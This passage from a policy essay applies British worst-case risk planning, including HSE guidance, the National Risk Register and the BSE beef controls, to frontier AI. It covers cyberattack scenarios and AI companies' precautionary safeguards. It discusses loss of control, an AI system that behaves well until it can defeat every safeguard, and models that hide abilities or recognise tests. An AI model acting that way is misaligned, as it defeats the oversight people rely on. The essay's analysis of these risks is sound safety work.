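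### Dangers nobody has thought of

A different criticism is that regulators and companies concentrate too much on the dangers they can name. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five AI companies' published plans for managing severe risks, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. It appeared in a series of individual writers' views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

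Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking into a minefield. Most of the companies had tried to avoid the risks they could detect. They had done less to improve their methods of detection, and had made almost no allowance for risks they could not yet detect.

The British test does not cover these undetected dangers, which the HSE would class as ignorance. This gap is probably wider for general-purpose AI than for most hazards the HSE deals with. A pesticide has a limited range of uses, whereas people can give an AI model almost any task and connect it to other software after its developer has finished testing it. Wide consultation, the HSE's main remedy for ignorance, would help to find some of these dangers but could not guarantee finding them all.

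Some of the gaps that Collman and colleagues identify are not cases of ignorance. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left this risk out of its commitments because it did not think anyone understood the capability well enough. Under the British approach, poor understanding alone would not have justified the omission. Combined with good reason to expect serious harm, it would have been a reason to consider precautions.

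Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk from their work, including risks they have not identified, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They argue that companies should put a number on even a guess, which they can revise as they learn more. Publishing the number would let outsiders challenge a company's confidence. But nobody could check the part that covered unknown dangers, and a precise figure could create the false impression of knowledge that Stirling criticised. A company could also easily choose a number low enough to justify carrying on.

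Precautions against known hazards may also partly protect against unknown ones. Collman and colleagues point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that has become dangerous in a recognised way may also have dangerous abilities that nobody has listed. If a regulator restricted access to the whole model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, fewer people could misuse its other abilities. A filter that blocked only questions about pathogens would not have this effect.

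## Building a plausible worst case for frontier AI

To apply the HSE's method to an AI hazard that nobody can assess with confidence, a regulator needs a credible scenario. The scenario must be free of contradictions, and each step between the model and the harm should have some support, such as a test result, a past attack or an explanation that other experts can examine. The steps must also be able to happen together. A criminal gang using AI to disrupt one water company is a credible scenario. The same gang could conceivably disrupt every water company in the world on the same day, but nobody has explained how.

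### The reasonable worst case in the National Risk Register

The British government already writes scenarios of this kind for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for these risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

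The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an earlier, more detailed description of the method. A scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible", and officials had to support it with material such as intelligence reports, reliable data or historical precedent. They could generally include a risk if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year or, for attacks, credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability and that Britain was vulnerable.

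The register's scenario is close to the "most likely" worst case, the milder end of the HSE's range. The HSE also allows more extreme scenarios when less is known. Under the earlier register method, officials could leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it, though they kept it under review. The HSE builds scenarios because such evidence is missing, so an AI regulator that copied only the register's method could exclude the hazards that most need precaution.

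Loss of control over an AI system would be hard to include under either of the register's tests. There is no record that could show a 1 in 100,000 chance of it, and nobody can reliably establish whether an AI system has anything like intent. A regulator could adapt the test for attacks by asking whether models have the necessary abilities, whether they have acted against instructions, and whether people could stop them.

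The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or people's way of life. It uses different methods to assess chronic risks and sudden emergencies. The AI entry in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* concentrates on frontier AI and covers problems such as biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation and easier cyberattacks. Officials must also show how chronic risks could worsen sudden ones. The guide to the register gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

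In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), the security minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government kept all the risks under review, and pointed out that AI was already among the chronic risks. None of the new entries described in the guide to the 2026 register is a loss-of-control scenario.

The chronic category suits a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, but not an AI system that suddenly escapes its developer's control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and the register could do the same.

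### How AI rules define catastrophic harm

AI rules use casualty and financial thresholds to define which risks are serious enough to cover. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. People often shorten the first part to "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out the injuries.

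The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that killed 200 people might therefore fall outside the definition if a human hacker had closely directed the model.

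OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, uses figures close to California's. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own plan for managing the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm". OpenAI says it chose this threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

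| | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

The *Preparedness Framework* definition comes from the version OpenAI issued in April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further, but it was still applying it in September.

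These figures are minimums for deciding which risks count, so they cannot serve as worst cases. An accident that killed 51 people and one that killed 5 million would both pass California's threshold, but they would require very different preparations. Unlike the HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, the figures also don't include how often such an accident may happen.

### A procedure for writing the scenario

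A regulator could combine the HSE's approach with the register's demand for evidence in five steps:

1. Name the hazard, the actor and the route to harm.
2. Decide which steps on that route rest on evidence.
3. For the other steps, assume the worst value that someone can support.
4. Set bounds on the consequences.
5. State what evidence would change each assumption.

Naming the route to harm makes a scenario specific enough for experts to check. "AI could cause a cyber disaster" is too vague. If the scenario is that a criminal group uses a model to enter a hospital's network and disable its patient records, experts can ask whether the group could obtain the model, whether the model could get into the network, and how long the hospital could work on paper.

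The worst supportable value is the most pessimistic one that a test, a comparison or a sound explanation can justify. OpenAI made an assumption of this kind about its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that recent tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On OpenAI's scale, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra while it gathered more evidence. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

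The company had assumed that Astra was at the next level of a published scale, not that it could do anything imaginable. The assumption proved correct, but one case is not enough to tell how often such assumptions will be correct.

The assessor should also check whether the uncertain steps depend on the same unknown. Suppose an attack has four uncertain steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But if all four would succeed with a highly capable model and fail otherwise, the chance is 1 in 10. The number of things that would have to go wrong is therefore a much weaker reason to dismiss an AI disaster when one improvement in a model could make all of them more likely.

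A regulator can use physical facts to bound the consequences, such as how many people a water company serves and how long repairs take. Loss of control is harder to bound, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade it as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control, depending on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. A regulator could write a bounded scenario in which AI agents disrupt a country's payment systems for a month before people regain control. Planners could prepare for this disaster without having to consider the end of humanity.

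### Risk models that use expert estimates

Some researchers also ask experts to put numbers on each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), contains nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

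Barrett and colleagues obtained some estimates through a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see each other's answers and then revise their own. They obtained others from AI models that simulated experts. Both the experts and the models estimated how a given score on two tests of hacking ability would affect the steps of an attack. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The results suggested that AI made attacks more effective and faster and let attackers reach more targets, but in different ways for different attacks.

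An approach like this makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts may agree that AI helps attackers get into a network but disagree about whether it helps them do damage once inside, and a test could examine that step. The simulated experts are a weakness, because a model's estimate may repeat common opinions without adding knowledge. The hacking tests also predate the models of late 2026.

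The Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler method in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

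The experts mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that a model released in April 2025 already had. The forecasts for that summer's laboratory trial were wrong in the other direction. These mistakes suggest that experts can underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests and overestimate how much those improvements help people in practice. Their estimates may therefore be more useful for comparing safeguards than for determining the actual risk.

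### A worked example: a cyberattack on a water company

Suppose a regulator wants a scenario for an AI-assisted attack on a water company. The hazard is a model that can find and exploit security flaws with little guidance, and the actor is a hostile group with access to it. The group enters the company's network, reaches the systems that control the water supply, and disrupts them.

Parts of this route are well supported. Hostile groups attack utilities. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, cites an attempt to disrupt Poland's energy systems in December 2025. AISI's tests show that the best models can break into a well-protected network when nobody is defending it. There is less evidence about whether a model could reach a utility's control systems while people were trying to stop it, or about how long the company could keep the water running by hand.

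The 2026 register has a new entry for an attack on a water company's control systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of such an attack at 5–25% over two years, the period used for malicious acts. The scenario includes up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. It can serve as the most likely worst case. The harms in the other two columns below are illustrative.

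| | Most likely | Most likely worst | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Attackers disrupt the company's office computers, but the water keeps flowing | The company loses control of its supply systems and takes months to recover | Attackers disrupt several water companies and part of the electricity supply together |
| Harm | Stolen data and a few million pounds in costs | Up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs | Thousands of deaths and tens of billions of pounds in costs |
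| Safeguards at the utility | Prompt security updates, backups and staff training | Separate control systems, manual operation and emergency water | Varied equipment and suppliers, and national reserves |
| Safeguards at the AI developer | Monitoring for misuse and closing attackers' accounts | Giving only vetted users access to the strongest cyber abilities | Strong protection against theft of the model, and delaying release if necessary |

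The worst case still has to be plausible. A group would struggle to break into several companies separately on the same day, but one attack might reach them all if they use the same software. A single failure affected many organisations at once in the global IT outage of July 2024, and trouble spread through an electricity network in the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal. Neither was an AI attack, but both support the assumption that several essential services could fail together.

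The number of deaths could rise faster than the number of companies affected. Ten attacks with 200 deaths each would kill 2,000 people, but each company might get less outside help than it would if it were the only one in trouble. With ten companies short of water, there might not be enough tankers. The guide to the register warns that a water shortage lasting weeks or months could overwhelm normal responses, and that the authorities might then consider evacuating people.

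The choice of scenario affects which precautions people take. A company that plans only for the most likely case may have good backups of its customer records but no way to run its pumps without computers. If a government plans only for the worst possible case, it may want to keep the model from everyone, including the security staff who could use it to find and fix flaws. Manual operation is useful in both of the more serious cases, so it is a good investment even if officials cannot agree on how likely each one is.

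The choice of scenario also changes which rules apply. With 200 deaths, the middle scenario is well above California's threshold for casualties, but it counts as a catastrophic risk under the cyberattack provision only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It falls short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, though the worst possible case could reach that level.

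Each assumption needs a test that could change it. The regulator could lower its estimate of deaths if an exercise showed that staff could run the water supply by hand for a month. If a model defeated active defenders in a realistic simulation of a utility, the regulator should assume that attackers could reach the control systems. An inventory showing that most water companies relied on one supplier would make the worst possible case more credible.

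### Extinction as an unbounded worst case

For some AI hazards, the worst outcome anyone can describe is the death of every human. This outcome can outweigh everything else if a regulator includes it in an ordinary comparison of risks.

The register's water attack scenario, a 25% chance of 200 deaths over two years, averages 25 expected deaths a year. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so it would match that average if its annual probability were only 1 in 320 million. No available evidence could distinguish that probability from one a thousand times smaller. The ranking of the two hazards would then depend on a number that nobody could defend, and the calculation would favour almost any measure claimed to make extinction slightly less likely.

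Leaving extinction out altogether would also be a mistake. Many AI researchers think its probability is far higher than 1 in 320 million, so their concern does not depend on multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, took a similar position on AI systems that evade human control. In remarks quoted by the House of Lords Library, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm.

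A regulator could leave extinction out of the calculation and instead ask whether a decision opens a well-supported route to a permanent loss of control. If it does, the regulator can look for safeguards that block the route, such as limits on what an AI system can access or a reliable way to shut it down. The HSE reasoned similarly when it objected to the Chernobyl type of reactor.

Another reply is that a lesser disaster would probably come first, so planning for bounded loss of control would also protect against extinction. This is often true, since a system that cannot escape from a company's computers cannot take over the world from outside them. But the reply fails if a capable system behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat every safeguard at once. The lesser disaster would then never happen, and controls designed for it might not work. Planners therefore still need a separate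 scenario for strict loss of control, even though they cannot sensibly quantify it.

### Missing precedents and understated abilities

The register's method relies partly on historical precedent, which hardly exists for the most serious AI hazards. R2P2 warns that accident records can mislead even in established industries. A small or narrow sample may leave out important accidents, while a broad one may include accidents that developed differently. AI has both problems. Attacks that used the models of 2024 are a poor guide to attacks using the models of late 2026, and the history of all computer failures includes many that have nothing to do with AI.

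Precedents are often easier to find for the consequences of an AI disaster than for its causes. People without clean water face much the same dangers whether the cause is an AI model, a human hacker or a burst main. The British government therefore prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A regulator can likewise base the harm in a scenario on past disasters and make assumptions only about how AI might cause it. This does not work for permanent loss of control over AI, because its consequences have no close precedent either.

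Tests can also understate what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get results from it. OpenAI allows for this in its *Frontier Governance Framework* by treating a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

That rule needs a limit, because nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability. An assessor could base the margin on how much earlier models improved after release. If they solved 40% of a test's tasks at release and 55% six months later, once people had built better tools for them, the assessor could add 15 percentage points to a new model's score when writing the scenario. A larger margin would need its own justification, such as signs that the model had recognised the test. But assessors cannot tell from past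 improvements how much a model is deliberately hiding, so this method works better for hacking ability than for loss of control.

### Harm from many developers together

A worst case written for one developer can miss harm that comes from the whole industry. California's definition covers only a single incident and the contribution of one developer's model. If criminals used several companies' models in 30 separate attacks that killed 10 people each, 300 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. The earlier method for the British register had a similar gap because officials scored only single events, though they also had to identify risks that might occur together. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios alongside its 87 separate risks.

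Small risks also add up across developers. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 9.6%, even though each developer could honestly describe its own risk as low.

A company may also argue that its model adds little danger because a rival's model already offers the same help. If every company reasons this way, models can become steadily more dangerous even though each one seems to make little difference. Two provisions partly address this problem. SB 53 lets developers disregard publicly available information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI model that includes frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so competitors' new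 releases do not raise the baseline.

Neither remedy produces an estimate for the industry as a whole. Individual companies cannot easily make one, because they do not know what their rivals have found in private tests. A government could ask each company for the necessary information and write the joint scenario itself.

### Separate scenarios for separate decisions

Many of these difficulties arise when people expect one worst case to guide every decision. A water company deciding how much emergency water to store needs to know how long its own supply might fail. A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider attacks on many companies, since the developer may be unable to withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. A government deciding whether to let developers train a system more capable than any human expert should also consider permanent loss of control.

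Using several scenarios has support in British planning. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the method behind the register, recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers a set of possible futures for AI instead of a single forecast. Exploratory scenarios need not be worst cases, but they can expose an assumption that all the worst cases share, such as that only a few companies will have the most capable models.

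Critics could object that this makes it easier to choose a convenient scenario. A developer might use the most likely case when deciding on a release and leave the worst possible case to the government, while the government assumes the developer has dealt with it. HSE-style scenarios are also narrower than a full risk assessment, as R2P2 acknowledges, so a danger can be missing from all of them.

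The register's method offers a practical defence, because each risk has an owner in government who must write the scenario and answer challenges from experts. An AI regulator could similarly require each decision to have a named owner, a published reason for the scenario, and an explanation of who is responsible for anything worse. A developer that excluded permanent loss of control from its release decision as too extreme would then have to identify who was considering that danger and check that they had agreed to do so.

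## Provisional controls and the evidence that lifts them

A precaution based on a worst-case scenario should last only as long as the scenario remains credible. Under British guidance, regulators should review such precautions, but they decide when to do so and how much evidence they need before relaxing one.

### Review without a deadline

In the last of its six stages of decision-making, the HSE reviews the decision "after a suitable interval". It asks whether the measures did what it intended, whether the information behind them was sound, and whether better data would have led to a better decision. The full results can take years to appear, so the HSE may begin by checking whether firms have introduced the measures.

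The HSE wrote most of this guidance with stricter controls in mind. It expects new knowledge or technology to show that a higher standard is appropriate, and it wants periodic reviews of tolerable risks to look for further measures. It also holds that any option it adopts should improve or at least maintain standards of health and safety. An official who wants to remove a control therefore has to argue that people will be about as safe without it, for example because the danger has shrunk.

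ILGRA is more open to relaxing precautions. It tells departments to keep precautionary decisions under active review and revisit them when new information reduces the uncertainty. The Regulatory Policy Committee quotes Treasury advice that, where precautions are expensive, officials should monitor the situation continually, build in specific review points and be ready to act quickly on better information.

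A single deadline for all precautions would sometimes lift them before the research was finished. A laboratory may be able to test a solvent in months, whereas experiments on a disease as slow as BSE take years.

The lack of a standard of evidence is harder to excuse, because ILGRA's test for invoking the precautionary principle implies one. The principle no longer applies if thorough research leaves no good reason to expect harm, or if scientists learn enough to assess the risk in the ordinary way. In the second case the control may stay in place, because an ordinary assessment may find it worth its cost. But ILGRA does not say how thorough the research must be or how confident the assessors must be, so an official who is nervous about lifting a control can always ask for another study.

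### The ban on beef on the bone

In 1997, experiments on cattle with BSE found infectivity in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells beside the spine, before the animals showed symptoms. One experiment suggested that bone marrow might be infective too. The government's BSE advisers, SEAC, reported on 3 December. The chief medical officer, Sir Kenneth Calman, said he would be very concerned if ministers knowingly left infective tissue in food, according to Hansard (1999).

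A ban on selling beef on the bone took effect on 16 December, after a one-week consultation. The agriculture minister, Jack Cunningham, said he had acted "on a precautionary basis" (Food Law News, *Bone-in Beef Ban Takes Effect Tonight*, 1997). The ban covered about 5% of beef sales, worth £140 million a year (Tasker, *The long wait for beef on the bone*, 1999).

SEAC thought the risk was very small. It estimated a 95% chance that the ganglia in food would cause no human cases and a 5% chance that they would cause one, though it warned that the number could be as high as ten (Hansard, 2001). The ban removed only part of that risk, because about 24% of the ganglia that reached consumers were in cuts sold on the bone. The rest were attached to meat that butchers had already taken off the bone.

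The cost was high by comparison. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1999), an opposition MP said the ban cost about £25 million to set up and £77 million a year to maintain. The new agriculture minister, Nick Brown, did not confirm the figures and replied that the policy was "not cost driven".

A rough calculation shows how much that decision mattered. SEAC's central estimate was that all the ganglia eaten in 1997 would infect 0.05 people, so a ban on 24% of them would prevent about 0.012 infections a year. At £77 million a year, each infection prevented would cost about £6.4 billion. With the highest estimate, 11 infections instead of 0.05, the figure falls to about £29 million, still nearly three times the £10 million that the HSE's value of £1 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10 would allow. The calculation leaves out bone marrow and any benefit from greater public confidence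 in beef.

Calman's successor, Liam Donaldson, reviewed the ban in January 1999 and advised ministers to keep it. He proposed another review six months after 1 February to examine the decline of BSE in cattle, the enforcement of other controls, the pattern of human disease and any new research. He explained his caution in evidence published with the Welsh Agriculture and Rural Development Committee's *Inquiry into the ban on bone-in beef*. Ten people had died of variant CJD in the last quarter of 1998, more than in any earlier quarter, and nobody had yet assured him that the other controls were working. He also thought that removing a control was "a different order of decision" from imposing one.

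The chief scientific adviser, Robert May, told BBC radio that there was "not much of a case" for the ban, according to FWi's *T-bone ban lacks science, says adviser* (1999).

By July, officials estimated that about 500 infected cattle could still enter the food supply unnoticed, but that only between 0.7 and 9.1 of them would be close enough to developing symptoms to endanger people. However, inspectors had found significant breaches of the cattle identification rules at 11% of the farms they sampled, and more sensitive tests of bone marrow would take another three to five years. Donaldson nevertheless concluded that lifting the ban would add a risk that was "tiny and unquantifiable in any meaningful way".

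The chief medical officers for Wales and Scotland wanted to wait. Ruth Hall, in Wales, wrote the same month that the evidence had changed little since February. Donaldson had asked how much risk would come from lifting this one ban, whereas Hall gave more weight to how little anyone knew about the disease. The criteria could not settle the matter because they listed what to examine but not what result would be good enough to lift the ban.

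Ministers waited for all the chief medical officers to agree, which they did at the end of November after seeing new modelling from Oxford. Shops could sell beef on the bone again from 17 December 1999, two years and a day after the ban began. The ban on using the bones in manufactured food stayed in place, because marrow might still be infective and people could not tell whether a soup or gravy contained it. The remaining regulations lasted until 2008 in England and Wales, according to TSO's *The Beef Bones Regulations 1997* (1998).

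### The over-thirty-months rule

A much more expensive control began in March 1996, when the government banned the sale of meat from most cattle slaughtered at over 30 months old. Fewer than 100 of Britain's roughly 180,000 cases of BSE had developed in younger animals. The authorities destroyed the older cattle and compensated farmers, which cost an average of £320 million a year according to an official appraisal, the Senedd's *The Bovine Products (Restriction on Placing on the Market) (Wales) Regulations 2005* (2005).

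The Food Standards Agency began a review of the rule in July 2002. BSE cases fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to 343 in 2004. Other EU countries already allowed older cattle to be used for food if they tested negative, so the main question was whether testing would protect people in Britain nearly as well as the rule did.

The Food Standards Agency's *The review of the OTM rule* (2005) explains how the agency gave different parts of the decision to different people. Researchers at Imperial College estimated the risk, and a government laboratory modelled it separately to expose any discrepancies. SEAC then reviewed the science. A group that included farmers, vets and consumer representatives weighed the risk against the cost and practicality of each option. The agency's board advised ministers, who made the decision. Unlike in the BSE crisis, the scientists had to judge only the risk.

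In 2003 the modellers estimated that replacing the rule with testing would cause about 0.03 extra cases of variant CJD over 60 years, with an upper limit of 1.9. In July the agency advised ministers that the change was justified.

A survey of stored appendix and tonsil tissue then suggested that more people were infected than the number of deaths implied. SEAC's members disagreed about how to use the survey, so the modellers ran one analysis based on the survey and another based on deaths. SEAC recommended the more pessimistic approach and told the modellers to assume that the tissue test had missed half of all infections. The central estimate rose about 17-fold to 0.5 cases, and the upper limit rose to 2.5.

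The board reached the same conclusion in July 2004, because the rule cost so much that even a large error in the estimate made no difference. If replacing the rule saved £1 billion over five years, keeping it would have cost £2 billion per case prevented on the central estimate and £400 million on the highest.

Before the rule ended, the agency wanted proof that testing would work. An independent group set the requirements, oversaw trials and reported in August 2005. Testing replaced the rule on 7 November 2005, more than nine years after the rule began and over three years after the review started.

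Cattle born before August 1996 stayed out of the food supply permanently. EU rules would have required Britain to find and cull the animals reared alongside each infected one, and ministers thought this too difficult to do in the older herds. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, also wanted these cattle kept out because BSE was more common among them.

In December 2008 the agency supported a further relaxation, raising the age for BSE testing from 30 to 48 months, after hearing that surveillance would remain effective, according to The Cattle Site's *FSA Advises UK to Increase BSE Testing Age* (2008). In 2011 it accepted a rise to 72 months on a similar condition.

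### Precautionary safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have also adopted safeguards before establishing that a model needed them. Anthropic did so in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that crossed this capability threshold.

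The company therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is meant to prevent such misuse and stop thieves from copying the model. The measures include filters that check conversations as they happen and more powerful filters that check afterwards for attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic exempts some users from the filters. It had prepared the standard before any of its models required it, because it expected future models to come closer to the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

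OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it added the safeguards for that level. It took the same precaution with GPT-5 the following month.

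These safeguards have since become routine for the companies' strongest models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold, which concerns new kinds. That judgement left the existing safeguards in place and meant only that Anthropic saw no need to add the stronger ones attached to the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

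### How a company can lower a safeguard

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it "may remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. The company promised to keep testing the model but set no date for a decision.

The rules at the time made it easier to keep the safeguards than to remove them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could use the weaker ASL-2 standard only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model moving up to ASL-3 also had to undergo a follow-up assessment, but this was to confirm that it did not need even stronger safeguards. These priorities are sensible for a dangerous technology, but they meant that the original doubt about Opus 4 could remain unresolved indefinitely.

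The two companies' 2025 policies also allowed each to lower its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

A competitor's carelessness can reduce the benefit of a company's safeguard, although it does not make the company's own model less dangerous. A criminal who can get the same help elsewhere loses little when one company refuses. A regulator could accept that argument under the ALARP test, but only with evidence that the competitor's model offers the same help.

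Anthropic has since reorganised its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provision for outside reviewers. One appendix contains commitments related to competitors, and the safety levels have moved to another.

There is no public sign that either company has cleared one of its 2025 models and then removed the precautionary safeguards. OpenAI did resolve its doubt about Astra's hacking abilities, but it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

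Companies have found it easier to change the standard. On 14 May 2025, just over a week before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders against whom ASL-3 security had to protect a model. This weakened a promised safeguard without any new evidence that the model was less dangerous, though the change may have been reasonable, because defending against a skilled employee with authorised access is very difficult. Such changes can come quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and version 3.4 followed less than five months later.

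Provisional decisions can also make it harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused Anthropic of abandoning an earlier promise. One reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. If a company has promised to do something once a model crosses a threshold, it could adopt the safeguards and still say that the promise did not yet apply.

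### Conditions for relaxing an AI safeguard

The beef controls suggest some conditions that a developer could meet before it relaxed a precaution:

- It names the uncertainty that led to the safeguard.
- It arranges a test that could count against relaxation, and agrees beforehand what result would keep the safeguard in place.
- Someone with no financial interest in the outcome judges the result.
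- It relaxes the safeguard in stages.
- It keeps the means to restore the safeguard quickly.

Suppose a company wants to stop a filter from blocking questions about a common laboratory technique. The company does not know whether answering them would let beginners complete dangerous work that they would otherwise fail to finish. The absence of attacks would not settle this, because the filter may have prevented them. The company would have to test the model without the filter, in secure conditions and using a harmless substitute for the dangerous work.

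The test would also have to be large enough to detect a problem. If 5% of beginners succeed with the filter in place, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% without it. The novice biology trial of 2025 had 153 participants in total. If a company ran another trial of that size and found no effect, the result would be too weak to justify removing the filter.

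Agreeing on the standard in advance would help avoid the kind of disagreement that delayed the return of beef on the bone. The company might, for example, promise to keep the filter unless the trial ruled out a doubling of the success rate. It could not decide afterwards that a worrying result was good enough. Critics would also find it harder to demand further research after a reassuring result.

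Whoever judges the evidence needs authority as well as independence. Outside reviewers can point out that a test was badly designed, but the company may still make the final decision. In the review of the over-thirty-months rule, the independent group had more influence because the Food Standards Agency had advised ministers not to act until the group was satisfied.

Removing the filter in stages limits the harm if the judgement is wrong. The company could first remove it for university laboratories it had vetted, then for customers who had proved their identity, and only later for everyone. At each stage, it would need to look for misuse and wait long enough for any to appear. A few weeks without detected misuse would be weak evidence if a serious misuser needed months to prepare.

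The order in which a company relaxes its safeguards also matters. Donaldson was willing to allow beef on the bone partly because much more important controls would remain. He warned that returning tissues such as brain and spinal cord to food would pose a "significant and unacceptable risk". An AI developer could likewise relax a filter on low-risk questions, which it can switch back on if needed, while keeping strong protection against model theft, since it cannot recover every stolen copy.

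The developer could keep the decision reversible by leaving the filter running without letting it block anything. The developer would then know how often the filter would have intervened, and could restore blocking the same day if the pattern became alarming. This is impossible once a company has released a model for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A company should therefore treat such a release as permanent and require stronger evidence for it.

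### When the evidence is about an older model

Relaxing the beef controls became safer over time because each new generation of cattle had eaten cleaner feed. Evidence from one year therefore usually overstated the danger in the next. Evidence about AI tends to understate the danger of later models, because each new model is likely to be more capable. A study that finds one model harmless may be out of date before the researchers have analysed the results.

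A developer could relax safeguards only for a particular version of a model. Similarly, the government allowed older cattle into the food supply only if they had been born after July 1996. A new model would start with the full safeguards, and so would an old one connected to powerful new tools, since the tools could change what it can do.

Different models can already have different safeguards. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model, under the ASL-2 standard while keeping ASL-3 for its larger ones.

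This approach could leave companies little reason to do the research. A proper trial takes months, and a company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The company could save effort by comparing the new model with the old one on quick tests, and extending the relaxed controls to the new model only if it scored no higher. But if both models answered nearly every question correctly, the comparison would not show which was more dangerous.

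Evidence about obstacles outside the model may stay useful for longer. If compulsory screening reliably stopped beginners from buying dangerous DNA, for example, that finding would remain relevant when the next model appeared. Researchers would have to check that each new model could not help people evade the screening, but they would not need to repeat the whole laboratory trial.

### Permanent controls and commercial pressure

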